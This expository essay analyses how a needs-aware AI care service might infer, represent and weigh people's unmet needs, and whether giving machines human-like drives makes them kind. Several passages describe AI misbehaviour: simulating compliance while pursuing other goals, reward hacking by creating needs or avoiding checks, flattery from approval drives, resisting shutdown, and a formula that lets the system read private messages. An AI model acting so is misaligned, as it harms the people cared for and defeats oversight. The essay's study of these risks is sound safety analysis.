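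They cite an ontology for representing human needs that Human published with three colleagues in 2017. In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things a program can record and how they can be related. If the ontology followed the distinctions in the 2022 article, it would treat "need" and "satisfier" as separate kinds and connect them through a relation such as "satisfies", for a particular person in particular circumstances. A program could then detect that "Ben needs a nurse's visit" puts a satisfier where a need belongs, although the vocabulary couldn't show whether Ben has the need the visit would satisfy.

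To represent needs, Human and Watkins suggest using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's formulas for the probability that a cause was necessary or sufficient for an effect. Suppose that Ben has lunch with a neighbour every week and stays well. The probability of necessity is the chance that he would not have stayed well without the lunches. If instead he has no lunches and is unwell, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that lunches would have made him well. A high probability of necessity would suggest that Ben needs the lunches to stay well, while a high probability of sufficiency would make them worth trying. But both probabilities depend on what would have happened otherwise, which is seldom possible to work out from a log of what did happen.

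Human and Watkins acknowledge that they leave much unresolved. They offer no single definition of need and doubt that one would be desirable. They also don't decide whether a program should model a need as a constant, a variable, a function, a process or a state of the whole system, so a number with a set point is only one option. *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, a short editorial by Watkins and Human (2022), lists further unanswered questions, including how to measure needs, rank them and know when one has been satisfied. In the notation, choosing a set point means answering many of these questions. Whoever sets Ben's need for company at 6, for example, has decided how much company he must have, and writing that decision as a number makes it look much more scientific than it was.

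### Inferring what Ben lacks

The service has to infer Ben's level of company from his behaviour, what he and other people report, and what it knows of his circumstances, because nobody can measure it directly. When he refuses visits, he may have a low set point and all the company he needs, or he may have a large shortfall and be too depressed to do anything about it.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh such explanations. The service multiplies the probability it gave each explanation beforehand by the probability of the new evidence if that explanation were true. It then scales the results so they add up to 1.

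In a study by Ferreira and colleagues, 45% of the 166 residents who completed a screening questionnaire had scores that indicated depressive symptoms. Suppose that, for lack of a better figure, the service starts with a 45% probability that Ben is depressed and a 55% probability that he has enough company. The other inputs below are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if he has enough company | Probability if he is depressed | Updated probability that he is depressed |
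|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 45% |
| He refuses visits | 0.6 | 0.8 | 52% |
| He has stopped cooking | 0.1 | 0.5 | 85% |
| He says he is fine | 0.9 | 0.6 | 78% |

For the refusal, the calculation is 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 for depression and 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 for enough company. The probability of depression rises only from 0.45 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.33), or about 0.52, because both explanations make a refusal likely. The fact that he stopped cooking is much stronger evidence of depression, since contented people seldom stop. His assurance that he is fine is some evidence against depression, but depressed people often say this too.

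If depression would mean a shortfall of 4 in company and the other explanation a shortfall of 0, a 0.78 probability of depression gives Ben an expected shortfall of about 3.1, which is wrong in either case. It is better for the service to record both possibilities and look for evidence that would show which is true, perhaps by asking his doctor to ring him.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. The residents in Ferreira and colleagues' study were mostly women, their average age was 81, and all of them lived in institutions. If only 10% of men in Ben's position are depressed, the same evidence gives a 33% probability that he is depressed, instead of 78%. The calculation also treats the refusal and the cooking as independent once the service knows which explanation is true. Severe depression would probably cause both, so multiplying their probabilities may count some of the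 evidence twice.

A worse problem is that both explanations could be false. Two-thirds of the nursing-home residents had an unmet eyesight or hearing need, and Ben may be refusing visitors because he can't follow what they say. Bayes' rule only updates the probabilities of explanations already on the list, so the service would keep dividing its confidence between contentment and depression even if Ben needed a hearing aid.

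The service should ask Ben directly what he needs, but his answers may conflict with those of the people who care for him. *Identifying and Addressing Unmet Needs in Dementia*, a study that used a German version of the Camberwell assessment, had answers from both the patient and the caregiver in ten cases. It used the caregiver's answers, citing evidence that people with dementia often report considerably fewer unmet needs than their caregivers do. That doesn't prove the caregivers right. A review, *Addressing inequity in palliative care provision for older people living with multimorbidity*, describes a Dutch study of 141 nursing-home residents in which residents and nurses disagreed most often about accommodation, company and daytime activities. Residents put accommodation among their most frequent unmet needs, while the nurses' list included residents' behaviour, which may be more of a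 problem for the nurses than for the residents. The service should keep Ben's own report separate from its estimate, so that a person reviewing the case can see where they differ.

Any estimate the service makes will also go out of date. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users and had GPT-4o fill in psychological questionnaires as if it were the author. The 26 scales included autonomy, competence and relatedness. About 73% of the variation in scores was between posts by the same person, and only 27% was between people. If that is right, recording that Ben is a solitary man is a poor substitute for finding out how he is this week. But the 73% includes measurement error, possibly a lot of it, since the two methods used to extract information from the posts had an average correlation of only 0.06 on the same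 scale. The researchers reply that the methods agreed much better on the overall shape of each profile, with an average correlation of 0.71. Even so, the study is better evidence against storing needs as permanent traits than for trusting any single score.

### Whether language models recognise needs

A language model is a natural candidate for this kind of inference because its training text includes so much about how people behave when they are ill or lonely. In the bachelor's thesis *Can Social Concepts Support Value Conflict Resolution in Language Models?* at Delft University of Technology, Biro (2026) tested models on an easier task, predicting what a person would do from a profile of their needs.

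Biro combined 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory with 11 social contexts, such as health and work, and had the model Gemma 4 31B write a dilemma for each of the 616 pairs. Each dilemma came with six possible actions, ranging from strongly in line with the value to strongly against it. One dilemma resembles Ben's case. A therapist prescribes solitude for someone recovering from burnout, but friends and family insist on daily gatherings.

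Two small models, the 2B and 4B versions of Google's Gemma 3n, then predicted which action a human would most likely choose. The baseline prompt contained only the dilemma and the actions, while the others added a profile that rated the pressure of each of Maslow's five needs from 1 to 5. Of the 13 profiles, five had one dominant need, six were milder, and two combined needs that Maslow thought unlikely to be strong together, such as bodily needs and self-actualisation. Biro ran the models three times on each combination of dilemma and profile, and varied the order of the prompt's parts.

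Most profiles made little difference. The six actions sat one point apart on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5, and profiles that stressed bodily needs, safety or belonging generally moved the average choice by less than 0.05. The profile dominated by esteem had the largest effect, moving the smaller model by 0.56 but the larger one by only 0.05. Biro describes the 0.56 shift as stronger alignment with the value, but under the thesis's own formula a positive shift means weaker alignment, so its direction is unclear. Some of the effect may also be confusion, since around 70% of the smaller model's biggest shifts under that profile came with less consistent answers.

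Biro suggests that models represent values well but capture less well the psychology that determines which value takes priority. The experiment can't establish this because it had no human choices for comparison. Nobody knows how much a strong need for belonging should have changed the answers, and in many of the dilemmas that need may hardly matter. Only one person checked each scenario. A care service would also presumably use a far more capable model.

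Other recent tests require models to infer what people need. In *PASK* (2026), a model reads a fragment of what a user said, along with a profile, and decides whether the user needs help and what kind. On the cases that called for help, scores ranged from 18.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 83.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. Many models were good at helping or at staying silent, but not at both. A care service that offered help too often would pester Ana, and one that stayed silent too often would miss Ben's decline.

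*AURA* (2026) used questions that imply an unstated need. Someone who asks where Lin Wei is, for example, may want to know whether she is free. Literal answers covered 22% of these needs, compared with 73% for a system that could reason before answering and 80% for one that also explicitly inferred the user's intent. The advantage of explicitly inferring intent was no longer statistically significant without the worked examples in the prompt.

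*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi et al., 2026) scored 16 models at 624 points in simulated conversations where the user had implied a need without stating it. The best model passed 72.9% of the time when it had to pick up on a single early detail. Once the user had signalled that the task was over, the best pass rate was 37.2%, and 14 of the 16 models were below 20%. In one such case, a user mentions loading a hatchback for an event, and a good reply suggests loading last whatever has to come out first. This weakness is worrying in Ben's case, because he is likely to say that everything is fine and that will be all.

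Most of what these tests count as needs, though, are unstated requests or useful tips, and failing to meet them, as with a badly packed car, doesn't cause serious harm. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 250 scenarios in which an immediate preference gets in the way of a long-term goal. Long-term goals are closer to needs, but they are still things the user wants.

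*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) tests models on the needs defined by self-determination theory, which are autonomy, competence and relatedness. Four models advised seven synthetic help-seekers, and GPT-5.4 rated how far each conversation supported or frustrated those needs. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored best on autonomy and relatedness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the most support for competence. The evidence is limited because the help-seekers were not real people and the rater was itself an AI. A model can also be supportive in conversation without noticing that someone has stopped eating.

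### Errors that come with the record

A system that records needs can easily record a satisfier, a particular way of meeting a need, instead. *Open-Set Living Need Prediction with Large Language Models* (Lan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in PIGEON, a system that predicts the needs of customers of Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery and other local services. The study used about 15 million purchase records from Beijing and Shanghai. Given a time, a place and some past purchases, a language model guesses what the customer needs, but some of its first guesses were like "eat a KFC burger". A second step rewrites the guess to fit a framework of needs based on Maslow's hierarchy. In Beijing, this raised the share of actual purchases that appeared among the system's top 20 suggestions from 14.9% to 16.6%.

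In a care service, the mistake would be more serious. If Ben's record lists "visits" as the need, two visits a week from someone he can't stand will bring the shortfall to zero, even if the machine makes no attempt to game the measure. If he then refuses the visits, the service may conclude that he needs nothing.

PIGEON's second step also introduces an error, because Lan and colleagues had the model include only needs that services on the platform could fulfil. This suits a company that wants to recommend services, but a care service built the same way would drop Ben's grief from the record if nobody nearby offered bereavement counselling. Testing the system against purchases adds to the bias, because the test misses needs that don't lead to a purchase, such as those of a man too depressed to order dinner.

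The table of satisfiers can also wrongly generalize one culture's habits to everyone. If most people in the data find company at coffee mornings, the service may enter +3 for coffee mornings for every person. It might then judge a woman to be isolated because she never goes to one, even though she eats with three generations of her family every evening. Keeping separate entries for each person, as Eᵢⱼₖ allows, helps if the service learns those entries from the person. Human and Watkins want needs-aware AI to be pluralist, but they also warn against treating every proposed way of meeting a need as equally valid. Which meals belong in Ana's table may depend on her upbringing, but the service shouldn't list a herbal tea that has no effect on her blood sugar.

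Correcting these errors requires information about the person, so trying to make the service more accurate encourages surveillance. PIGEON's results suggest how much accuracy depends on such information. When Lan and colleagues removed all purchase histories from the prediction step, the Beijing figure fell from 16.6% to 5.7%. Removing only the customer's own records lowered it to 13.9%, but the system still used the customer's past purchases to find similar customers. In Ben's case, the most informative evidence was that he had stopped cooking, which the service could learn only by monitoring his kitchen or his shopping. Without that evidence, its final estimate would have been 42% instead of 78%.

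Lan and colleagues acknowledge that others could use predicted needs to manipulate customers, target their vulnerabilities or charge them more. Human and Watkins worry that a system could abuse reciprocity by offering to meet a need only if the person does something in return. They recommend federated computation, which keeps data distributed instead of in one central store. This limits who can access Ben's shopping records, but it doesn't stop the service from drawing conclusions about him. He should have a say in those conclusions too. He might let the service see his grocery orders but not his messages, and have a nurse ask him about the rest.

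## Giving the machine human-like drives of its own

Even a care service with a perfect record of Ben's shortfalls needs something to make it act on them. The simplest option is to make reducing people's shortfalls the machine's only goal. The alternative is to give the machine several drives of its own, as an animal has, and make concern for people one of them. It might then have one drive to keep its power supply up, another to resolve confusion, and a third to act when Ben is lonely.

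Some people favour this second design because they think a machine without drives could never become generally intelligent. Others favour it because they think human kindness grows out of drives, and they hope a machine's kindness could too.

### From Psi theory to a machine that talks

One family of designs derives from the Psi theory of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, which explains behaviour in terms of the needs an agent must regulate. Joschka Bach developed the theory into MicroPsi, an architecture for artificial agents. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) builds on two later frameworks that Bach's work inspired. The first, OpenPsi, adjusts settings such as arousal as the agent's situation changes. The second, MetaMo, places two "overgoals" above the agent's ordinary goals: individuation, which favours staying the same and keeping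 within safety limits, and transcendence, which favours exploration and growth.

MetaMo also has a stability condition. If F is the rule that updates the agent's motivational state, then any two states x and y must satisfy d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, where d measures how different two states are, c is less than 1 and ε is a small allowance. Roughly, this means that small disturbances die away. This is useful, but an agent that consistently neglected Ana would also meet the condition.

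Designers of earlier architectures mostly had agents with bodies in mind. Mikeda and Goertzel replace hunger and thirst with needs that suit conversation: competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, affinity, legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits), nurturing and aesthetic coherence. The machine tries to keep each need within an acceptable band instead of maximising it, so a drive to nurture shouldn't lead it to smother Ben with attention.

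The machine's need to nurture is different from Ben's need for company. The machine has a shortfall in nurturing when it judges that somebody isn't getting enough care from it. A long, cheerful chat might remove that shortfall but leave Ben as lonely as before.

Each need produces an urge, given by uᵢ = ωᵢ × φᵢ(tᵢ − nᵢ). Here tᵢ is the target, ωᵢ is the need's importance, and φᵢ is a function that can make large gaps count disproportionately. Mikeda and Goertzel define nᵢ as the deficit, but the formula makes sense only if nᵢ is the current level, because otherwise a growing deficit would weaken the urge.

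The machine's needs and urges then determine six settings that govern how it thinks. Arousal, for example, is the sum of the urges and makes the machine more ready to act, while "resolution level" controls how much detail it considers. The machine calculates these settings before it interprets what the user has just said, so the same remark from Ben could get a brisk answer one day and a careful one the next.

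To choose what to do, the machine combines two methods. The fast one acts on the most pressing need with little deliberation. The slow one compares several possible actions against all the machine's goals. The final preference for an action a is

π(a) = λ × π_fast(a) + (1 − λ) × π_slow(a)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. It rises with urgency and arousal and falls when the situation seems to require careful thought. Suppose Ben rings at two in the morning, sounding desperate. With invented numbers, the fast method gives 80% of its preference to talking with him and 20% to waking his neighbour, while the slow method gives 30% and 70%. If λ is 0.7, talking gets 65% and wins. If λ is 0.2, it gets only 40%, and the machine wakes the neighbour. Designers would have to set λ very carefully, because the most urgent cases are often the ones where a hasty choice does most damage.

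The slow method scores each action as follows:

Score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (∏ⱼ Cᵢⱼ)^(1/pᵢ) × ∏ₖ (1 − Dᵢₖ)

For each goal i, w is its weight, the C terms are considerations in favour, p is the number of those considerations, and the D terms are objections. Mikeda and Goertzel intend a strong objection, especially one about legitimacy or safety, to work almost as a veto. But in their formula, an objection reduces only its own goal's contribution to the score. Suppose the service could read Ben's private messages to find out how he is. Nurturing has a weight of 0.7 and scores 0.9. Legitimacy has a weight of 0.3 and scores 0, because the objection is total. The weighted sum is 0.63. Asking Ben instead scores 0.4 for nurturing and 0.9 for legitimacy, which comes to 0.55, so the service reads the messages. Designers could repair this by applying objections about legitimacy to the whole score.

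Mikeda and Goertzel report no test of the architecture and describe their work as a synthesis, not a complete implemented system. They work through two examples on paper. In one, a student arrives at a meditation session in distress, the agent's pressure to nurture rises sharply, and it empathises and then guides the student's breathing. The example assumes that the student responds well. They concede that a system could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else, and they recommend keeping its motivational states and actions open to audit.

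### Reward as a fall in total shortfall

A machine with drives must also learn which actions satisfy them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a rule for how animals do it. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions such as temperature and blood sugar, and reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring reward. Keramati and Gutkin connected the two by defining reward as a fall in drive:

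D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Here hᵢ is the present level of a condition, hᵢ* is its set point, and m and n are adjustable. When m and n both equal 1, the drive is the sum of the distances between the levels and their set points. Unlike the shortfalls in Ben's record, these distances are the agent's own and include surpluses as well as shortfalls, since an animal can be too hot as well as too cold.

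Suppose the care service has a shortfall of 3 in power and 4 in its concern for Ben, so its total drive is 7. Visiting him reduces the concern shortfall by 3 but uses power, raising that shortfall by 1. Recharging reduces the power shortfall by 3.

| Order | Drive after step 1 | Drive after step 2 | Rewards | Total | Total if step 2 counts for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit, then recharge | 5 | 2 | 2, then 3 | 5 | 4.7 |
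| Recharge, then visit | 4 | 2 | 3, then 2 | 5 | 4.8 |

Without discounting, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, so the order makes no difference and the total depends only on the starting and finishing points. The machine could let Ben sink into a crisis, then rescue him, and earn the same reward as if it had kept him well throughout. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimises discounted deviations from the set points. In the example, the machine recharges first and Ben waits.

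The rule also prevents a machine carer from gaining reward by creating a need and then meeting it. If the machine makes Ben lonelier by 3 and then cheers him up again, its total reward is −3 + 0.9 × 3 = −0.3. This protection depends on deducting reward when a shortfall grows. If the designer rewarded only improvements, the machine would gain reward by making Ben lonely and then cheering him up.

The rule can teach an agent to act before anything is wrong. In an experiment Keramati and Gutkin cite, animals received a distinctive cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without the ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to compensate in advance. Simulated agents using the rule learned to do the same. A care service might similarly learn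 to reorder Ana's insulin while she still has plenty.

Copying animals more closely has a drawback, though. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 because the rule then matches known features of animal behaviour. For instance, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal and less rewarding to one with another severe shortfall. With n = 4 and m = 3, a visit that reduces the machine's concern for Ben from 4 to 1 earns a reward of about 5.3 if the machine has all the power it needs, but about 0.7 if it has a shortfall of 6 in power. Helping would therefore be least rewarding during a power cut, when Ana and Ben might depend on the machine most. The plain sum avoids this because the visit earns 3 in both cases.

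### Proposals that put people among the drives

The learning rule works with any list of drives, so someone has to decide which drives to include and what role people play in them. In *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines*, Mark Waser (2010) proposed a hierarchy with a fixed super-goal at the top that is best for everyone, including machines. Reflexive sensations and emotions at the bottom should keep the machine's behaviour roughly correct even when it is immature, mistaken or the target of sabotage.

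Waser developed the idea in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014). A seed self is a simple agent that can learn and improve until it matches a typical human learner. Waser borrows the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition of morality as what regulates selfishness and makes cooperative social life possible. The machine would pursue this goal deliberately, and emotions like guilt and shame, which it could not edit, would reinforce it. Waser wants those emotions to be able to overrule the machine's calculations, because people often use clever reasoning to excuse what they wanted to do anyway.

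He would score an action's morality by measuring how it affects other individuals' pursuit of goals that almost everyone shares, such as survival, self-improvement and community. A late insulin delivery would score badly because it threatens Ana's survival.

Waser's morality is not clearly humanist, however. He rejects always putting human needs before a machine's, and he doesn't want selves treated differently because of what they are made of. In a power shortage, his care service would presumably weigh its own need for electricity against Ana's. That may seem fair to someone who thinks a machine's needs can matter morally, but the conflict arises only because the designers gave the machine that need.

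Morgan Waser's *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System* compares Maslow's needs with five drives: self-preservation, rationality, self-improvement, resource collection and community. Bodily needs create the drive for self-preservation, the need for safety leads to collecting resources, the need for love goes with community, and esteem and self-actualisation both rely on self-improvement. Rationality helps with all of these needs. Waser expects the drive for community to restrain a machine, since people mostly follow rules to avoid looking bad and losing the advantages of belonging to a group.

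Four of those five drives concern the agent's own success, and she defends the fifth, a drive for community, largely on the grounds that groups give the agent safety, shared resources and a chance to specialise. A care service gets none of these benefits from Ana. A drive for community would therefore protect her only if the machine valued company for its own sake, as people often do, and kept valuing it when it no longer benefited the machine.

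Sarma and Hay (2016) suggest in *Mammalian Value Systems* that human values consist of mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of cultural history. Many mammals experience attachment, loss, playfulness and anxiety, so the brain systems behind them might give an AI a good first approximation of what people care about. The AI would then refine it by observing people. They give the example of a household robot without this start that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious, misses what the pet means to the family, and cooks it.

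Sarma and Hay don't make entirely clear whether they want the machine to have mammalian values or only to begin with a mammalian model of other people's. They describe an AI "constructed around a core mammalian goal structure", which suggests the first. But they also present, apparently with approval, Stuart Russell's principle that a machine should have no purpose of its own and no innate desire to protect itself. The second reading is much safer, since a machine can predict that Ben will become anxious when he is left alone without becoming anxious itself.

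The philosopher Carlos Montemayor makes a stronger claim in his book *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence* (2023), arguing that the best way to guarantee that machines share human values is for them to attend to the world in ways that satisfy needs similar to human ones. This has some plausibility, since people who have been hungry often notice hunger in others, but similar needs don't guarantee concern. Two people dying of thirst can understand each other's need and still fight over the only bottle of water.

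Another approach makes kindness itself an intrinsic motivation instead of relying on the machine's similarity to humans. The machine would find other people's welfare rewarding, as an animal finds food rewarding. It would maximise J = J_self + β × U_other, where J_self covers its own drives, U_other is the other person's welfare, and β sets how kind it is. Its designers would have to define welfare. If they defined it as how happy the person feels, a sufficiently capable machine might keep that person on a heroin drip.

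One researcher working on brain-like AGI, meaning AGI that learns much as a human brain does, would address that problem with two social drives. The first, a sympathy reward, makes other people's pleasure pleasant and their distress unpleasant, but on its own it leads to the heroin drip. The second, an approval reward, makes it pleasant to believe that others think well of you. In humans, it contributes to pride, honesty and respect for others' wishes, because people come to care about being a certain kind of person even when nobody is watching. A machine that took pride in respecting Ben's choices would have a reason not to drug him.

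An approval reward is risky because a machine that wanted admiration could flatter or manipulate people to get it. The researcher therefore hopes to base the machine's pride on a hatred of confusion and a love of working things out. A machine with these drives might come to admire others who share them, and take pride in being honest and clear. It would then have a motive for honesty, which a needs-based design otherwise has to add as a rule. This is a conjecture about how some people become scrupulous. The researcher expects the whole plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

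### When simulated agents help each other

Two groups of simulations bear on whether concern for others can work as one drive among several. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) based their first task on experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the other, the partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at every step. A run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row. The possessor learns from rewards, which are defined as reductions in drive.

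Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, running each 20 times. In two of them, they coupled the agents by adding half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own.

| Condition | Possessor sees partner's energy | Drives coupled | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Hardly ever to pass food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Hardly ever to pass food |
| Affective | No | Yes | To pass food often, needed or not |
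| Full | Yes | Yes | To pass food more selectively, when the partner was low |

In this task, an agent's drive is about 3.00 when its energy is low and 0.05 when it is high. Feeding a hungry partner reduces a coupled possessor's drive by half the difference, or about 1.47. A possessor with high energy shares, because passing the food adds only a 10% risk of becoming hungry, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. A hungry possessor eats first, because eating reduces its drive by 2.94. Without coupling, passing the food brings the same risk and no benefit, so the possessor has no reason to share even when it sees that its partner is starving.

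The pattern held in two harder tasks. In one, the possessor had to fetch food and carry it along a row of five positions. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and hunger or an accident could immobilise either one until its partner fed it. Yoshida and Man had already reported all three tasks in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), so the two papers count as one result.

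The 2025 paper adds a version in which the possessor can't read the partner's energy directly. Each agent shows an "expression" that depends on its energy, and the possessor learns to interpret expressions by studying its own. In the carrying task, pairs with this training survived about 350 steps on average in the cognitive condition, 2,147 in the affective condition and up to 2,812 in the full condition. A partner that starts at its set point and gets no food lasts about 333 steps, so possessors in the cognitive condition did little or nothing for their partners.

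This version supports Montemayor less than it might seem to. The possessor understands its partner through its own needs, but this works because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same mechanism for producing expressions. An AGI would not share Ben's face or nervous system, so its own states would be a poor guide to what his silence means. Coupled agents also survived much longer than uncoupled ones when the possessor had no training in reading expressions, which Yoshida and Man didn't expect and can't yet explain.

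In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026), Sanyal, an independent engineer, looked for the point at which an agent begins to help its partner. Sanyal wrote the agent's control rules by hand instead of having it learn them, and let the run continue if the partner died, which removed a possible selfish reason for keeping the partner alive. In a one-step task, the agent with the food starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent keeps the food when the coupling weight is below about 0.91 and gives it away when the weight is higher. Giving the food away leaves the agent at 0.54 instead of 0.79 and the partner at 0.44 instead of 0.19.

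In a longer task, the possessor had to fetch food and carry it past a hazard. When living and moving used little energy, the possessor helped at a weight of 0.25, the lowest nonzero weight Sanyal tried. When they used more, it did not help at any weight up to 1. It also stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed it a false signal about the partner's energy. The simulation gives the same result every time, so these figures are exact for this program but don't show how much other agents would vary.

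In both studies, agents helped when another's distress counted as their own and was weighted heavily enough to offset what they lost by helping. The finding that observation alone did not lead to helping is less informative than it looks. Sanyal acknowledges that with a weight of zero, information about the partner could not affect the possessor's decision. Yoshida and Man's possessor could have used what it saw, but its rewards provided no incentive to do so.

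The results also give little support to the idea that a machine should have needs of its own. In Yoshida and Man's formula, the possessor's reward is the fall in its own drive plus half the fall in its partner's. The second term, which is kindness as an intrinsic motivation, produces all the helping. The first term makes the possessor feed itself before its partner. A designer could drop the first term and leave an agent that ate only to stay alive and keep its partner fed. Sanyal's version differs a little because the partner's distress affects the agent's choice through the agent's internal states, but it still competes there with the agent's own distress.

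The agents also had no easy way to cheat, because passing food was the only action that could relieve a partner's distress. People who find suffering unpleasant sometimes cross the road to avoid it, and a care service might likewise learn that it can relieve its own distress by no longer checking on Ben. To prevent this, the coupling would have to depend on Ben's actual condition, even when the machine isn't checking on him.

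### Whether the human example carries over

The central argument for human-like drives doesn't depend on these simulations. Some people with ordinary human drives treat others well when nobody is making them, so a machine with the same drives could too. This is hard to dispute as a claim about what is possible, provided the machine is similar enough. The argument also has an advantage over many ideas in AI safety because it starts from minds that people have observed for thousands of years.

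The brain-like AGI researcher also argues that if beings with human motivations can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too, and that if such beings can't, humanity is in trouble whatever it builds. The second claim overlooks that a flawed AGI could run thousands of copies of itself, whereas a flawed person has limited reach and eventually dies.

The argument's main weakness is that it shows only that a machine with human-like drives could be kind, not that it would be. The drives that produce devoted nurses also produce carers who steal from their patients. A family hiring someone to look after Ana would want to know whether that particular person is kind, not just that some people are. Designers similarly have to know what makes some people kind rather than cruel, and whether they can reproduce it in a machine.

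Part of the difference may lie in the drives, some of which nobody would want in an AGI. People seek dominance and status and fight to stay alive, and Sarma and Hay's own list of mammalian emotions includes anger and territoriality. But designers could choose which drives to include. For example, they could leave out spite by building the machine to respond to everyone as a friend. It could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victim.

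That reply works only if designers can separate the drives from one another. People may understand another person's anger partly by briefly feeling a version of it, in which case a machine that couldn't be angry might misread Ben when he shouts at it. Self-preservation is even harder to remove. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has argued that almost any goal gives an agent reason to stay running and gather resources, because it can achieve little once it is switched off. A care service with no survival drive would still have some reason to resist being switched off, for Ana's sake. It would lose that reason if a better service were ready to take over, but a machine that valued its own survival would still have a reason to resist. Leaving out the survival drive therefore reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

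Mark Waser replies instead that an intelligent machine with enough foresight would see that ignoring others' interests eventually brings out "the villagers" with "pitchforks and torches". When critics asked what would happen if the machine were too powerful to threaten, he answered that many diverse agents will eventually outperform a single giant one, so sociability is the better long-term strategy. He admits that a badly designed machine could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem, which is why he wants built-in emotions. His case therefore depends more on those emotions than on the machine's foresight.

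Even if designers knew which drives they wanted, they might not be able to write them down. Neuroscientists have no complete account of how the brain produces sympathy or pride. To build a sympathy reward, designers would need a machine with concepts that correspond to human emotions, a way to identify those concepts from outside, and a mechanism that applies them whenever the machine deals with a person. The researcher who proposes the two social drives accepts that no comprehensive model of human emotions exists and doesn't know how to get one soon.

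The best reply is that engineers needn't copy the brain. They could use existing software to detect faces and voices, and connect a reward to whatever the machine infers about the person's feelings. Yoshida and Man got helping behaviour by adding a single term. But the partner being helped had only one need, which was represented by a number. With real people, it would matter if the machine overlooked someone or mistook an object for a person. A machine that recognised people by their voices might feel nothing for Ana if she only sent text messages, and one with a looser test might spend Ben's visiting hours comforting a teddy bear.

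Finally, upbringing may account for much of the moral development that the argument attributes to drives. Children spend years, in a human body and at human speed, among people who comfort them, correct them and can refuse to play with them. An AGI with the same drives might learn something quite different. Sarma and Hay imagine an AI that begins with mammalian values and refines them by analysing all of humanity's digitised literature and film. That would fill part of the gap by teaching it a great deal about how people are brought up. But children don't learn to share mainly by reading about it, and the machine would lack experiences such as losing a friend by being selfish.

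A defender can answer that upbringing depends on drives that are already there. Praise and shame teach a child only because the child already cares what other people think, and many mammals look after their young with little or no culture. This is a good reason to think that drives are necessary in humans, but it doesn't show that they are enough. The simulations can't settle the question, because the experimenters set the strength of the coupling by hand and the partners who depended on the possessor had no way to teach it to behave better. A more informative experiment would give a set of agents identical drives, train some with partners who can refuse and retaliate and the rest with passive ones, and compare how they treat a stranger.

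## Weighing needs that compete

A care service will sometimes be unable to meet all of Ana's and Ben's needs, whether it acts from its own drives or only from their records. Suppose the records show a shortfall of 8 in health for Ana, 5 in company for Ben, and 3 in autonomy for each. The service has a few spare hours of staff time. Under option A, a nurse visits Ana and cuts her health shortfall to 6. Under option B, a carer Ben likes has lunch with him, which cuts his company shortfall to 1. Under option C, someone helps both of them rearrange their timetables so that carers come when they choose, which removes both autonomy shortfalls.

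### Five rules

The service could compare the options by any of five simple rules. Dᵢₖ is again person i's shortfall in need k, measured here after the service has acted. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | What the service minimises | After A | After B | After C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total shortfall | Σᵢₖ Dᵢₖ | 17 | 15 | 13 | C |
| Least sum of squares | Σᵢₖ Dᵢₖ² | 79 | 83 | 89 | A |
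| Strict priority by type | Σᵢ Dᵢₖ for health, then for company, then for autonomy | 6 | 8 | 8 | A |
| Worst shortfall first | max Dᵢₖ | 6 | 8 | 8 | A |
| Threshold of 4 | number of shortfalls with Dᵢₖ > 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | B |

Under the plain total, the service chooses C because it reduces the total shortfall by 6, compared with 4 for B and 2 for A. Squaring each shortfall before adding gives more weight to reductions in large shortfalls. Cutting Ana's shortfall from 8 to 6 then lowers the total by 64 − 36 = 28, cutting a shortfall from 5 to 1 lowers it by 24, and removing two shortfalls of 3 lowers it by 18, so the nurse goes to Ana.

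Under strict priority, company matters only when the options tie on health, and autonomy matters only when they also tie on company. This morning, strict priority gives the same result as the worst-first rule because Ana's largest shortfall happens to be in health. If Ben's company shortfall were 9 and lunch could cut it to 5, the service would help Ben under the worst-first rule and Ana under strict priority.

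Under the threshold rule, the carer goes to Ben because only his lunch brings a shortfall below 4. Ana's improvement from 8 to 6 doesn't count, since 6 is still above 4. A designer who disliked this could instead minimise the total amount by which shortfalls exceed 4. That total would be 3 after option A, 4 after B and 5 after C, so the nurse would go to Ana.

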